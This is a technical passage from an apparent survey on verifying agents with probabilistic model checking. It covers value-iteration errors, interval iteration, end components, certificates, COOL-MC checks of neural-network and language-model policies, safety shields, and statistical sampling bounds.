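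One can reproduce such a failure by hand. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor with 41 positions, with success at one end and failure at the other. From the middle, it moves left or right with equal probability. From any other position between the ends, it moves one position further from the middle with probability 1/2 and otherwise returns to the middle. By symmetry, it succeeds with probability 0.5. But to reach success from the middle, it needs 20 favourable moves in a row, which have a probability of 1 in 2²⁰, or slightly less than one in a million. Value iteration therefore assigns the middle a value of 0 for 19 updates and about 0.00000095 at the twentieth. No other value changes at that update, so with a tolerance of one millionth the algorithm stops there and returns practically 0 instead of 0.5.

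These errors all make the computed probability too low, because value iteration starts from 0 and rises. The result is too pessimistic when the target is a goal, but when the target is a failure it makes the agent look safer than it is, and a test such as "the probability of a crash is at most 0.01" may pass when it should fail.

Large errors are not the rule, however. Giro (2012), in *Efficient computation of exact solutions for quantitative model checking*, compared PRISM's results with exact ones on three families of protocol models, and the difference was always below the tolerance. But a user cannot tell from the result alone whether the error is large. Measuring the change between updates relative to the size of the value can help with very small probabilities, but it does not guarantee accuracy either. A safe number of updates can in principle be computed in advance, but Brázdil, Chatterjee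 and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, point out that this number grows exponentially and is far higher than most models need.

### Approaching the value from both sides

Haddad and Monmege (2016), in *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs*, repair the stopping rule by running value iteration twice. One run starts with 0 in every undecided state and rises. The other starts with 1 and falls. The true probability always lies between them, so the distance between the two runs limits the error. In the task model the values for the start are:

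| Updates | From below | From above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.7176 | 0.7694 |
| 22 | 0.74849 | 0.75091 |
| 24 | 0.74909 | 0.75054 |

The algorithm stops when the two values differ by less than twice the tolerance, and returns their midpoint. With a tolerance of 0.001, it stops after 24 updates, one more than the unsound rule needed. The midpoint is 0.7498, with an error of about 0.0002.

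The guarantee can require far more than one update. On Quatmann and Katoen's small example, interval iteration took roughly 300,000 updates in both PRISM and Storm. Haddad and Monmege derive a bound on how slow it can be. Let η be the smallest positive transition probability, and suppose that from every state, under every policy, some path of at most I steps leads to a state where the outcome is settled. Then the probability that a run is still undecided after n · I steps is at most (1 − η^I)^n. For the task model, η is 0.1 and I is 2, so the bound shrinks by 1% every two steps, while the true probability shrinks by at least 40%. For the corridor, η is 1/2 and I is 20, so the bound shrinks by only about one millionth every 20 steps. Interval iteration is in fact slow on the corridor, where it needs millions of updates.

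Quatmann and Katoen get their upper bound in a different way, from the runs that have already ended. Take a Markov chain, and for each undecided state let a be the probability of reaching the target within k steps and b the probability of still being undecided after k steps. Suppose u is the highest reachability probability of any undecided state. For the state that has this probability,

u ≤ a + b · u, and therefore u ≤ a / (1 − b)

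The largest value of a / (1 − b) over all undecided states is therefore an upper bound on u, and the smallest similarly gives a lower bound. For the agent that always plays safe, a is 0.3 and b is 0.6 after two steps, from both the start and the choice state. Both bounds are then 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75, which is the exact answer. The method does less well when undecided states have very different chances of reaching the target, as positions near opposite ends of the corridor do. Quatmann and Katoen also extend it to MDPs. On their benchmarks, the method was on average about 20% faster than interval iteration.

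Optimistic value iteration first runs ordinary value iteration from below, then guesses an upper bound, for example by adding the tolerance to every value. As Brázdil and colleagues explain, it tests the guess with a few more updates. A guess that no update raises is a true upper bound. After 22 updates of the task model, both undecided states have the value 0.74849, so the guess is about 0.7495. Another update gives the choice state 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7495 = 0.7497, which is higher than the guess, so the test fails and value iteration continues from below. After 24 updates the guess is 0.75009, and the next update lowers the choice state's value to 0.75006.

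Storm now offers optimistic value iteration, and its default precision is one millionth. Volk and colleagues show that lowering the precision to 0.1 changed the reported chance of winning the full Orchard game from 0.6314 to 0.5815. A reported probability is therefore easier to judge if the report also gives the method and the precision.

### Why waiting creates false solutions

Approaching the value from above fails for some models, including a slight variant of the task model. Suppose the agent may also wait at the start, which leaves the maximum probability of success at 0.75. The equations become

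x_start = max(x_choice, x_start)

x_choice = max(0.3 + 0.6 · x_start, 0.5)

These equations have the solution x_start = x_choice = 0.75, but x_start = 1 and x_choice = 0.9 also satisfies them, as does any x_start from 0.75 to 1 with x_choice = 0.3 + 0.6 · x_start. Waiting leads back to the start, so its equation only sets x_start equal to itself. A value that is too high can therefore satisfy the equations even though no strategy reaches success with that probability.

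The smallest solution of the Bellman equations gives the true reachability probabilities. Value iteration from 0 converges to these probabilities because it counts only runs that have reached the target. Every solution is at least 0 everywhere, so the iteration starts at or below it. Raising the values on the right-hand side of a Bellman equation never lowers the result, so the iteration stays at or below the solution after every update, and so does its limit. With the extra action, linear programming still finds the true probabilities because it minimizes the sum of the values, and value iteration from below finds them too. From above, the values get stuck at 1 for the start and 0.9 for the choice state, so the two bounds never meet and interval iteration never stops.

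The cause is an end component, which is a set of states with some of their actions, such that these actions never lead out of the set and can take the agent from any state in it to any other. A policy can therefore keep the agent there forever. The start state with the action "wait" is an end component, and so is any area in which a robot can stand still or drive back and forth without risk. Brázdil and colleagues identify end components as the only obstacle to convergence from above.

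Haddad and Monmege find them with a known polynomial-time algorithm. It deletes every action that might leave the current set, splits the rest into groups of states that can all reach each other, and repeats this for each group. In the variant with waiting, the start and the choice state first form one group, because "go" leads from the start to the choice state and "safe" may lead back. "Safe" and "risk" may both leave the group, so the algorithm deletes them. The choice state then has no way back to the start, so the two states no longer form a group. "Go" now leads out of the set containing only the start, so the algorithm deletes it too, and the start remains with its waiting loop.

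For maximum reachability, the model checker replaces each such end component with a single state that keeps only the actions leading out. This doesn't change the maximum probabilities, because an agent inside the component can move to whichever state has the best exit and gains nothing by staying forever. In the example, the merger only removes "wait". The equations then have a single solution, and the values from above converge to it. For minimum reachability, states in an end component outside the target have value 0, because an agent can avoid the target with certainty by staying there forever. In the example, this changes the worst action at the choice state from taking the risk, which succeeds with probability 0.5, to playing safe, which succeeds with probability only 0.3 if the agent waits forever after returning to the start.

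End components also complicate the choice of a policy. Once the algorithm has the correct value of 0.75, "go" and "wait" look equally good at the start, since both lead to a state worth 0.75. A program that chooses between them arbitrarily may return a policy that waits forever and never succeeds. Forejt and colleagues avoid this by recording an action during value iteration only when it strictly raises the value of its state, which only "go" does in this example.

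### Certificates

Even a sound algorithm can give a wrong answer if its implementation has a bug or rounds a number badly. In *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) therefore have the model checker produce a certificate, which is a set of numbers that proves the result and is easy to check. The check does not depend on how the model checker found the numbers.

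A certificate for an upper bound gives each state a value between 0 and 1, with 1 for the target states. The certificate is valid if updating the values once with the Bellman equations raises none of them. To prove that success in the task model has a probability of at most 0.76, give the start and the choice state the value 0.76 and the failure state the value 0. The check takes three lines:

- "go" at the start: 0.76, which is no more than 0.76
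- "safe" at the choice: 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.76 = 0.756, which is less than 0.76
- "risk" at the choice: 0.5, which is less than 0.76

Therefore, no policy can succeed with a probability above 0.76. The proof uses the same argument as for the smallest solution. Value iteration starts from zeros, which lie below the certificate, and no later update rises above it, so the limit doesn't either. A claim of 0.74 would fail the check, because "safe" would give 0.744. The 0.76 certificate still passes if "wait" is added, because waiting gives 0.76 again.

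The same check works for safety. If failure is the target and we assign the value 0.5 to both the start and the choice state, "safe" yields 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.4 and "risk" yields 0.5. Neither exceeds the assigned 0.5, so no policy fails with a probability above 0.5.

A lower bound needs more evidence, because reversing the inequality would also admit the false solution with 1 at the start and 0.9 at the choice. Chatterjee and colleagues add a second number to each state, a rank, which shows that the agent can make progress towards the target. Success has rank 0. Any other state with a positive value needs a finite rank and an action that does not lower the expected value and may lead to a state of lower rank. Giving both undecided states the value 0.74, with rank 1 for the choice and rank 2 for the start, proves a lower bound of 0.74 on the maximum. At the choice, "safe" gives 0.744, which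 is above 0.74, and may lead to success. At the start, "go" keeps the value at 0.74 and leads to the choice, which has a lower rank. So the maximum lies between 0.74 and 0.76.

The false solution fails this test. "Go" would lower the value of the start from 1 to 0.9, so only "wait" qualifies, but "wait" leads back to a state of the same rank. The start therefore cannot have a finite rank, so the checker rejects the certificate.

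Chatterjee and colleagues proved the certificate rules correct in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. From these proofs they generated a checker that calculates with exact fractions. The software that builds the MDP from its written description and reads the files is still unverified. A certificate also concerns only the model, so it can be valid even if the model describes the agent badly.

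Researchers added certificates to Storm and tested them on 447 problems, each with a limit of 15 minutes and 16 gigabytes of memory. Most of the problems came from a standard benchmark collection, but the researchers added models from other sources because that collection has none with nontrivial end components. Storm solved and certified 396 of the 447 problems using exact policy iteration, an adapted form of interval iteration, or both. The certified lower and upper bounds had to agree to within one part in a million.

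Ordinary interval iteration often produced invalid certificates because computers usually store probabilities with a limited number of digits, and rounding a value in the wrong direction can break the inequality that the checker tests. One remedy was to round the lower values down and the upper values up. Another was to mix each new value with a little of the old one, which keeps the values from settling so close to the limit that rounding could change the test's result. The checks also exposed bugs in Storm while the researchers were writing the new code.

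Producing a certificate usually took less than twice as long as ordinary exact policy iteration, and about 1.5 to 4 times as long as ordinary interval iteration. Storm usually finished within a minute for models with up to 100,000 states, but ran out of time for most with more than ten million. The verified checker needed a few seconds for models with up to about 100,000 states and usually less than 30 seconds for those with up to a million. These costs are low enough for routine use on models of moderate size. (For continuous states, where a list of values is impossible, a function can play a similar role.)

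### Exact answers and their cost

If all transition probabilities are fractions, so are the reachability probabilities, and a program can compute them exactly. Junges and colleagues state the standard result that linear programming does this in polynomial time, which means the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. That size includes the number of digits in the probabilities.

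Linear programming takes polynomial time, but according to Brázdil and colleagues, it is often slower than other methods for models with more than a few thousand states. Giro computed exact answers faster by combining ordinary value iteration with the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Value iteration first produces a candidate policy. The simplex method then starts from this policy, checks it in exact arithmetic, and improves it if necessary. For one model with about 82,000 undecided states, the whole procedure took 21 seconds, including less than one second for the exact step. Without a candidate policy, the simplex method had not finished after an hour.

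The exact step was sometimes needed to find the best policy. In one version of a consensus protocol, PRISM did not find that policy at any tolerance its number format could represent, though the probability it reported was accurate to within the tolerance. The simplex method corrected the policy in about two seconds.

Giro also showed that the form of the simplex method used here is equivalent to policy iteration, and noted that its worst-case number of steps for reachability was unknown. An existing proof showed that the method is strongly polynomial for MDPs with a fixed discount factor, meaning that the number of arithmetic steps is bounded by a polynomial in the number of states and actions, however many digits the probabilities have. The proof did not apply to reachability, which has no discount factor.

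In November 2026 OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for general linear programming. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, counts this as solving one of the two big open problems in optimization. The linear program for maximum reachability has one variable for each state and one inequality for each action in each state, so we can infer that the new algorithm computes exact reachability probabilities with a limit on the number of arithmetic steps that depends only on these two counts. Writing a failure probability as 0.1000000001 instead of 0.1 would not raise that limit, although each step would involve longer numbers.

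*The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) discusses the other result, which concerns the geometry of linear programs. The simplex method moves along the edges of a many-dimensional solid from corner to corner, and the conjecture was that a reasonably short route always exists. Its refutation does not by itself show that policy iteration is slow. Any deterministic memoryless policy can be turned into any other by changing at most one action per state, so a short route between policies always exists, though policy iteration may not find it.

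Value iteration copes with larger models than linear programming does, but even it runs out of time or memory beyond a few million states. Brázdil and colleagues therefore construct only the part of the model that matters for the answer. Their algorithm gives every new state a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1, follows sampled runs from the initial state, and updates the bounds along these runs. It also looks for end components, which would otherwise prevent the upper bounds from falling. States that the runs have not visited keep their bounds of 0 and 1, so the bounds for the initial state are correct at every stage. In some models the bounds come close together after the algorithm has built only a small fraction of the states, but it has to build most of the model when many different runs contribute to the answer.

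## What does verification show about a trained agent in a known environment?

Training often produces a policy that is a neural network with thousands of adjustable numbers, called weights. We can't tell from the weights alone how likely the agent is to crash, but we can run the network on any given state to see which action it selects. Using only these actions and an MDP of the environment, a model checker can build the induced Markov chain. The methods of the previous section then give the reachability probability for this agent.

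### Building only what the agent can reach

COOL-MC is a tool that automates this procedure. Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *COOL-MC*, built it on top of Storm. The user supplies an MDP, a policy and a property in PCTL, and the tool proceeds as follows:

1. It gives the policy the features of the initial state, such as the agent's position and fuel level, and records the action the policy selects.
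2. It looks up this action in the MDP and adds every next state that has a positive probability, together with the transition. It ignores all other actions.
3. It repeats both steps for each new state until no new states appear.
4. It passes the finished Markov chain to Storm, which computes the probability.

For the agent that always plays safe in the four-state task model, COOL-MC would add all four states but leave out both transitions of "risk".

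The procedure uses only the network's outputs, so it works for a network of any size or design. Methods that translate the network itself into equations work for a narrower range of networks.

### How much smaller the model becomes

The number of states usually multiplies with every component added to a system, a problem known as state-space explosion. COOL-MC postpones this problem by including only the states and transitions that can occur under the policy. In one of the tool's test environments, a taxi has to transport passengers without running out of fuel. The full MDP has 8,576 states and 39,608 transitions, but a trained policy reaches only 252 of these states, with 507 transitions.

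The saving is smaller when chance controls most of the environment. In another test, an agent has to avoid two moving obstacles on a 10 × 10 grid. The full MDP has about 1.08 million states and 119 million transitions, and Storm ran out of memory on a laptop with 8 GB. Storm could handle the induced chain, which has 29 million transitions but still has 1,000,000 states, one for each way to place three objects on 100 cells. The policy controls only the agent's moves, so every arrangement remains possible. Most of the saving comes from keeping one of the four actions in each state, which leaves about a quarter of the transitions.

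On a 12 × 12 grid, the chain has 12⁶ = 2,985,984 states and 89 million transitions. COOL-MC built it in just under two hours but then failed to check it. A third obstacle on the 10 × 10 grid would multiply the number of arrangements by 100. Even for models that fit into memory, querying the network and building the chain take up most of the time. The 10 × 10 chain took 52 minutes to build and less than four minutes to check.

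### One policy compared with all policies

The result for one policy is easier to judge next to the best and worst results that any policy could achieve. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) computes all three for a model of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model is an MDP built from the records of about 17,000 intensive-care patients, with 717 states and 25 actions. Each action combines one of five dose levels of intravenous fluid with one of five dose levels of drugs that raise blood pressure.

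The probability of survival in this model lies between 0.633 and 0.8751, depending on the policy. The choice of treatment can therefore change survival by up to 24 percentage points, and about 12.5% of patients die even under the best policy. The trained network achieved the maximum, 0.8751. It had first learned to imitate an optimal policy that Storm had computed, and later training replaced every suboptimal action with an optimal one. The check therefore confirms that the network learned what it was taught, but it is no evidence that training would find the best treatment without such help.

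Gross also removed the network's inputs one at a time and recomputed the probability of survival. Removing the input for fluid given in the previous four hours lowered it by far the most. The policy may therefore mostly continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. That works in this model, where past doses and the patient's condition are closely related, but it could fail where they are not, and the survival probability alone does not show this risk.

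In a study of bridge maintenance, also titled *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) found that a trained policy was suboptimal. The agent maintains three bridges for 20 years with a budget that refills every four years. Each bridge has a condition rating from 9 (excellent) to 0 (failed). Under the trained policy, at least one bridge fails with probability 0.0355. The minimum over all policies is 0, so the failures are avoidable. The induced chain had 27,856 states and 227,468 transitions, compared with 156,579 states and 51 million transitions in the full MDP.

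In a further test, Gross changed the network's input so that it always showed one of the last four years, while time in the model passed as usual. The probability of failure rose to 0.075. The agent receives no reward after year 20, so later failures don't reduce its reward, and training had apparently produced a policy that neglects maintenance in the final years. The model's deterioration rates are largely invented, so neither failure probability applies to real bridges, but policies trained in similar environments could also depend on the year.

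Sometimes the policy is known but its inputs are not exact. A taxi's fuel gauge, for example, might not distinguish between 8, 9 and 10 units. In this case, Gross, Jansen and colleagues allow every action that the policy would select at any of these levels. This produces a small MDP instead of a Markov chain, and its minimum and maximum reachability probabilities bound the probability for the taxi with the poor gauge.

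### When the policy itself is random

Many trained policies choose actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the state. The first version of COOL-MC instead verified a simplified policy that always takes the most probable action. Gross and Spieker showed in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* that this can give misleading results. In a climbing game with falling objects, the simplified policy collided with probability 0 and the original policy with probability 1.

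Their method follows every action that has a positive probability and weights its transitions accordingly, as in the general formula for an induced chain. This makes the chain larger. For the climbing game it had 40,960 states instead of 8,192, and the whole calculation took 22 minutes instead of two and a half. The simplification does not always matter. In a game where a chicken crosses a busy road, both versions of the policy reached the other side with probability 0.7. (The maximum over all policies was 1.)

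### Language models as policies

A language model can also serve as a policy if someone translates between states and text. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, extended COOL-MC in this way. A prompt encoder describes the current state and the task in words, the model answers, and an action parser extracts an action from the answer:

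π(s) = parser(model(encoder(s)))

If the parser finds no valid action, it can use a default action. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the researchers fixed the random seeds to get the same answer each time they gave the same prompt. COOL-MC then builds the chain as before, with one prompt for each state.

They tested five models on three tasks. In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a slippery 4 × 4 grid with four holes in the ice. In the taxi task, it has to avoid running out of fuel, and in a simplified stock market it has to avoid losing all its money and stocks. The comparison policies are neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. The table gives the probability of the unwanted outcome:

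| Policy | Taxi: out of fuel | Frozen Lake: in the water | Stock market: bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | No result after five hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained network | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

Each number applies to the combination of model, prompt and parser. DeepSeek's taxi, for example, visited only six states, and in two of them the answer contained no valid action, so its perfect result may be partly due to the default action. The taxi prompt also left out the passengers and offered only the four directions as actions, so a 0 in that column doesn't show whether the taxi can do its job. The trained taxi policy in the original COOL-MC tests never ran out of fuel and also completed two jobs with probability 1.

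These results provide little evidence about current language models, because the five models tested date from 2024 and 2025 and were small enough to run on one ordinary computer, and the researchers did not try to find good prompts. The method also gives the model only the current state, with no memory of earlier steps. Adding the conversation so far to the state would remove this limit, but almost every step would then lead to a new state. Fixing the seeds makes the policy deterministic, and it may then behave differently from the same model in normal use, as it did in the climbing game. The researchers could not get the probabilities of the model's possible answers from the software, so they could not build the larger chain that a random policy requires.

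Speed is another obstacle. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, took more than four hours on the 17 states of Frozen Lake. Llama's chain for the stock market had 691 states, so a slow model can easily exceed a five-hour limit there. Agents that browse the web or write software have far more states and usually no MDP. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a 2026 survey, included no study that applies this kind of model checking to the plans of language-model agents.

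### Frozen Lake by hand

Frozen Lake is small enough that we can work out by hand how well any agent could do, and so judge whether a fall probability of 0.18 is high for a trained agent. Numbering the cells row by row from 0 makes the start cell 0, the goal cell 15, and the holes cells 5, 7, 11 and 12. The agent moves in the chosen direction with probability 1/3 and slips to each side with probability 1/3. If a move would take it off the grid, it stays where it is.

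The agent never slips backwards, so it can rule out falling into a hole on one side by choosing the opposite direction. Cell 4, for example, has a hole to its right, but if the agent chooses left, it stays in cell 4 or moves up or down. It can get from the start to cell 9 this way without any risk, though it may take many steps.

From cell 9 the best choice is down, which leads to cell 8, 10 or 13. From cell 10 it is left, which leads to cell 9, 6 or 14. The dangerous cell is 6, because it has holes on both sides. The agent's best choice there is left or right, each of which risks only one of the holes.

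Let v be the probability of reaching the goal from the start. The top row and cells 4, 8 and 9 all have this value, because the agent can get from any of them to cell 9 without risk. Writing x with a cell number for the other values, we get

v = (v + x₁₀ + x₁₃) / 3

x₁₀ = (v + x₆ + x₁₄) / 3

x₆ = (0 + v + x₁₀) / 3

x₁₃ = (v + x₁₃ + x₁₄) / 3

x₁₄ = (x₁₃ + x₁₄ + 1) / 3

The solution, laid out like the grid, is:

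| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 14/17 (start) | 14/17 | 14/17 | 14/17 |
| Row 2 | 14/17 | Hole | 9/17 | Hole |
| Row 3 | 14/17 | 14/17 | 13/17 | Hole |
| Row 4 | Hole | 15/17 | 16/17 | Goal |

These values also form a certificate that no policy reaches the goal from the start with a probability above 14/17, or about 0.82, because no action in any cell has a higher average than the cell's value in the table. In cell 14, for example, moving down is worth 16/17, or about 0.94, because the agent can't slip back up to cell 10. Moving right, towards the goal, is worth only (1 + 13/17 + 16/17) / 3, or about 0.90.

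An agent that follows this policy falls into a hole with probability 3/17, or about 0.18, which matches the trained network. Gross, Jansen and colleagues reported that, like this policy, their trained agent reached the goal from cell 10 with probability 0.76 (13/17) and fell only from cell 6. Its induced chain had 14 states and 34 transitions, the same as the policy worked out here if a fall leads from the hole to one extra end state. The network had apparently learned to play optimally, which was not clear from its training results, where its best average success rate over 100 episodes was only 0.56. One likely reason for the low rate is that the agent still chose some actions at random during training.

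The four language models that fell with probability 0.96 to 0.98 did hardly better than an agent that chooses a direction at random at every step, which falls with probability about 0.986.

Mistral's agent appears to get its result of 0, which looks like the best in the column, by staying in the top row, where it never falls but also never reaches the goal. Its induced chain has only 4 states and 10 transitions, which fits a policy that chooses UP in every cell of that row. Such an agent can only stay in place or slip sideways along the edge, so the two corner cells have two possible next cells each and the two between them have three each.

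This is the only way to avoid any risk of falling. After entering cell 4, an agent that always chooses moves with no immediate risk of a fall can still pass through cells 8, 9 and 10. From cell 10 it may slip into cell 6, where it can no longer rule out a fall. Ranking agents by `P=? [ F "water" ]` alone therefore puts an agent that does nothing useful above the one with the best chance of success. Adding `P=? [ F "goal" ]` shows the difference, because its value is 0 for Mistral and 0.82 for the trained network. The zeros in the stock market need the same caution, because a trader who never buys cannot go bankrupt.

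### Networks written by language models

Newer language models do well at a related task. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro the code of an MDP, a requirement and the shape of a small neural network, and had them write all the weights directly. COOL-MC then checked the network. In all 18 runs, on Frozen Lake, the taxi and the stock market, the network achieved the highest possible probability of reaching its goal before the language model had received any feedback from the checker. For Frozen Lake this was 0.822. (It is slightly below 14/17 because the model's probability of moving as intended is 0.33 instead of exactly 1/3.)

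These results are not directly comparable with those of the 2025 study, because here the language models could study the whole environment before designing a policy, while the earlier models had to name one action at a time. The environments are also public, so the newer models may have seen them in training.

The study also shows why counting good decisions cannot replace a reachability check. Two of the taxi networks chose an optimal action in only 39% of states but still completed both jobs with probability 1, because their mistakes were in states that did not affect the outcome. A stricter requirement was that the taxi complete two jobs without ever carrying a passenger on less than four units of fuel. After corrections based on a list of optimal actions, one network was right in 98.4% of states but met this requirement with probability 0, because it always ran into one of its few remaining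 mistakes. With feedback from the model checker, the language model repaired the network in one round.

A good result also covers only the property that was checked. All six taxi networks completed two jobs with probability 1. When Gross set the number of jobs to three, four of the networks completed them all with probability 1 and the other two with probability 0. The faults were in states after the second job, which the original check did not cover.

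### Blocking dangerous actions

Instead of checking a policy after training, a shield can block dangerous actions while the agent is learning or acting. For every state s′, a model checker first computes the minimum probability of reaching an unsafe state from there. The risk of taking an action a in state s is then

risk(s, a) = Σ_s′ P(s, a, s′) · Pr^min(reach unsafe from s′)

An action's risk is the probability of ending up in an unsafe state if the agent takes that action now and acts as safely as possible from then on. The shield blocks actions whose risk is above a threshold. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent receives a list of permitted actions at every training step. Other shields, such as the one in the sepsis study, let the agent choose freely and then replace the action if it is forbidden.

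A threshold of zero can block too much. In Frozen Lake, it would permit only UP at the start and keep the agent in the top row forever. But when a shield tolerates small risks, they add up. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) gives an example with three steps. In each of the first two, the agent chooses between a harmless action and one that fails with probability 0.1. The third step fails with probability 0.1 whatever the agent does.

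Suppose the probability of failure must not exceed 0.2. At the first step, the dangerous action has a risk of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so a shield with a threshold of 0.2 permits it. The calculation is the same at the second step, so the shield permits the dangerous action again. An agent that takes it both times fails with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. The total exceeds 0.2 because the shield calculates risk only from the current state onwards. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a shield of this type and acknowledges that it does not account for past risks.

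Remembering past risks would solve the problem in this example, but not in general. Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP in which no shield can guarantee the limit without interfering with some safe policy. In their proof, the agent enters one of two rooms at random, each with probability 0.5. Each room offers a harmless action and a fatal one that certainly leads to failure. If the limit is 0.5, a policy that takes the fatal action in only one room is safe. However, the shield has information only about the room the agent is in. If it permits the fatal action in both rooms, an agent that always takes it fails with probability 1. If it blocks the action in either room, it interferes with a safe policy.

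A safe shield therefore has to block some harmless policies, but some shields block fewer than others. Heck and colleagues construct one that at first permits only the safest actions. After each run, it reviews the choices it blocked and permits those that keep the worst-case probability of failure within the limit. In their experiments, this shield permitted significantly more than other shields with the same guarantee, although it may need a large record of past choices. Updating the shield after every step instead of after every run would break the guarantee.

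All these calculations need the transition probabilities of the MDP. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) estimates them while the agent explores, and computes the shield from the estimates. The agent has to explore before the shield is reliable, so the method has to balance exploration against safety. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) avoids a complete model by learning to predict whether a whole sequence of actions will end safely. In simulated navigation tasks, training was considerably safer than with a shield that looks only one step ahead, and the agents performed their tasks equally well. However, because the risk estimate is learned, it does not give the guarantee that a model checker can derive from a known MDP.

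## How is reachability estimated when the agent can only be observed?

The calculations so far all start from the transition probabilities of an MDP. For an agent that repairs software or works in a kitchen, usually nobody knows these probabilities. But an analyst can still run the agent many times, record each run as a trace, and estimate reachability from the traces. Statistical model checking counts how many runs reach the target. Model learning instead estimates a Markov chain from the traces and then computes the reachability probability in that chain. Counting is simpler and has well-understood error limits, but a learned chain also gives the probability of reaching the target from each state, which a monitor can use to raise an alarm before a failure.

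### Counting runs

In statistical model checking, the analyst runs the agent or a simulation of it n times and estimates the probability of reaching the target as the share of runs that reach it. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) explains that the method also returns a confidence interval. At a 95% confidence level, if the analyst repeated the whole procedure many times, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true probability.

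A standard result, the Okamoto or Chernoff bound, gives a sufficient number of runs in advance. The estimate lies within ε of the true probability, except with a chance of at most δ, if

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With δ = 0.05, this means 185 runs for an error of at most 0.1, 18,445 runs for 0.01, and about 1.8 million for 0.001. Reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many runs. The number of runs does not depend on the size of the model, and a simulation does not have to store the states it has left, so the method can handle models with billions of states.

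This bound allows for the worst case, in which the probability of reaching the target is near 1/2. *Global PAC Bounds for Learning Discrete Time Markov Chains* (Bazille, Genest and colleagues, 2020) uses a sharper bound that depends on the fraction of observed runs that reach the target. For an error of 0.01, it requires about 18,440 runs if half reach the target, but only 489 if none do.

Counting also requires every run to end with a clear result. A run that has not failed after an hour may still fail later, and Brázdil and colleagues note that most statistical methods handle only properties with a time limit or a discount. D'Argenio and colleagues instead restrict their models so that simulated runs end with probability one, but these runs can still be very long. In the 41-position corridor for which value iteration returned almost 0 instead of 0.5, 185 runs would be enough for an error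 of at most 0.1, but each run would take about 1.6 million moves on average.

### What a clean record shows

Safety tests often end without a single failure. If each run fails with probability p, then n independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still gives this result a 5% chance is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If n runs produce no failures, the "rule of three" puts the upper limit on the failure probability at about 3/n with 95% confidence, because a higher probability would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Thirty clean runs therefore only show that the failure probability is below about 10%. Three hundred clean runs lower the limit to about 1%, and a limit of one in a million takes three million. If one run fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n. The rule assumes that the agent stays the same, so a developer who repairs the agent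 after a failure has to start counting again.

Measuring a small probability takes even more runs than showing that it is small. The relative error depends mainly on how many failures the analyst sees, and keeping it within 10% at 95% confidence takes about 384 failures. If one run in a thousand fails, that means about 384,000 runs.

Brázdil and colleagues mention two techniques for rare events. Importance sampling makes failures more common in the simulation and corrects for this afterwards. For example, if a fault has probability 0.001 and the simulation raises it to 0.1, each run with that fault counts as 0.01 of a run. Importance splitting copies runs that have come close to a failure and continues each copy separately. Both techniques require control over the simulation, so they are of little use to someone who can only watch the agent work on a live website.

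### Why sampling can miss the worst policy

Counting the runs that reach the target estimates the reachability probability only under the policy that produced those runs. This is enough when the agent's policy is fixed and its environment is purely random. But to find the maximum or minimum probability over all policies, the analyst has to decide which policies to simulate.

D'Argenio and colleagues use lightweight strategy sampling, which represents each policy by a single 32-bit number. Whenever the simulation reaches a state with several actions, it hashes this number together with the state and uses the result to select an action. The same number always leads to the same action in the same state, so it defines a deterministic memoryless policy without a table of choices. The program draws many such numbers at random, estimates the reachability probability for each, and keeps the best.

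The highest estimate among the sampled policies is a statistical lower bound on the maximum probability, because at least one policy does that well. It gives no upper bound, since the sample may have missed a better policy. Suppose a lock needs 20 correct choices in a row, with two buttons at each step, and a wrong choice ends the run. The maximum probability of opening it is 1, but a random policy has a one in 1,048,576 chance of making every correct choice. A program that samples a thousand policies will almost certainly report 0, so if opening the lock is the failure, the system will appear perfectly safe.

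Testing many policies also makes it more likely that at least one confidence interval is wrong. With 100 policies and separate 95% intervals, the chance that all the intervals are correct can be as low as 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. D'Argenio and colleagues therefore divide the permitted chance of error among the policies, so an overall level of 95% requires a level of 99.95% for each of the 100 intervals.

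Brázdil and colleagues show that sampling can also give an upper bound on the maximum reachability probability if the analyst can choose the actions. A variant of their algorithm for large models does not need the transition probabilities, because it adjusts its bounds using many observed outcomes. If the runs stay in one region for long enough, the algorithm assumes that the region is an end component, which is probably correct. They present this variant mainly as a proof that such a guarantee is possible.

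### From traces to a Markov chain

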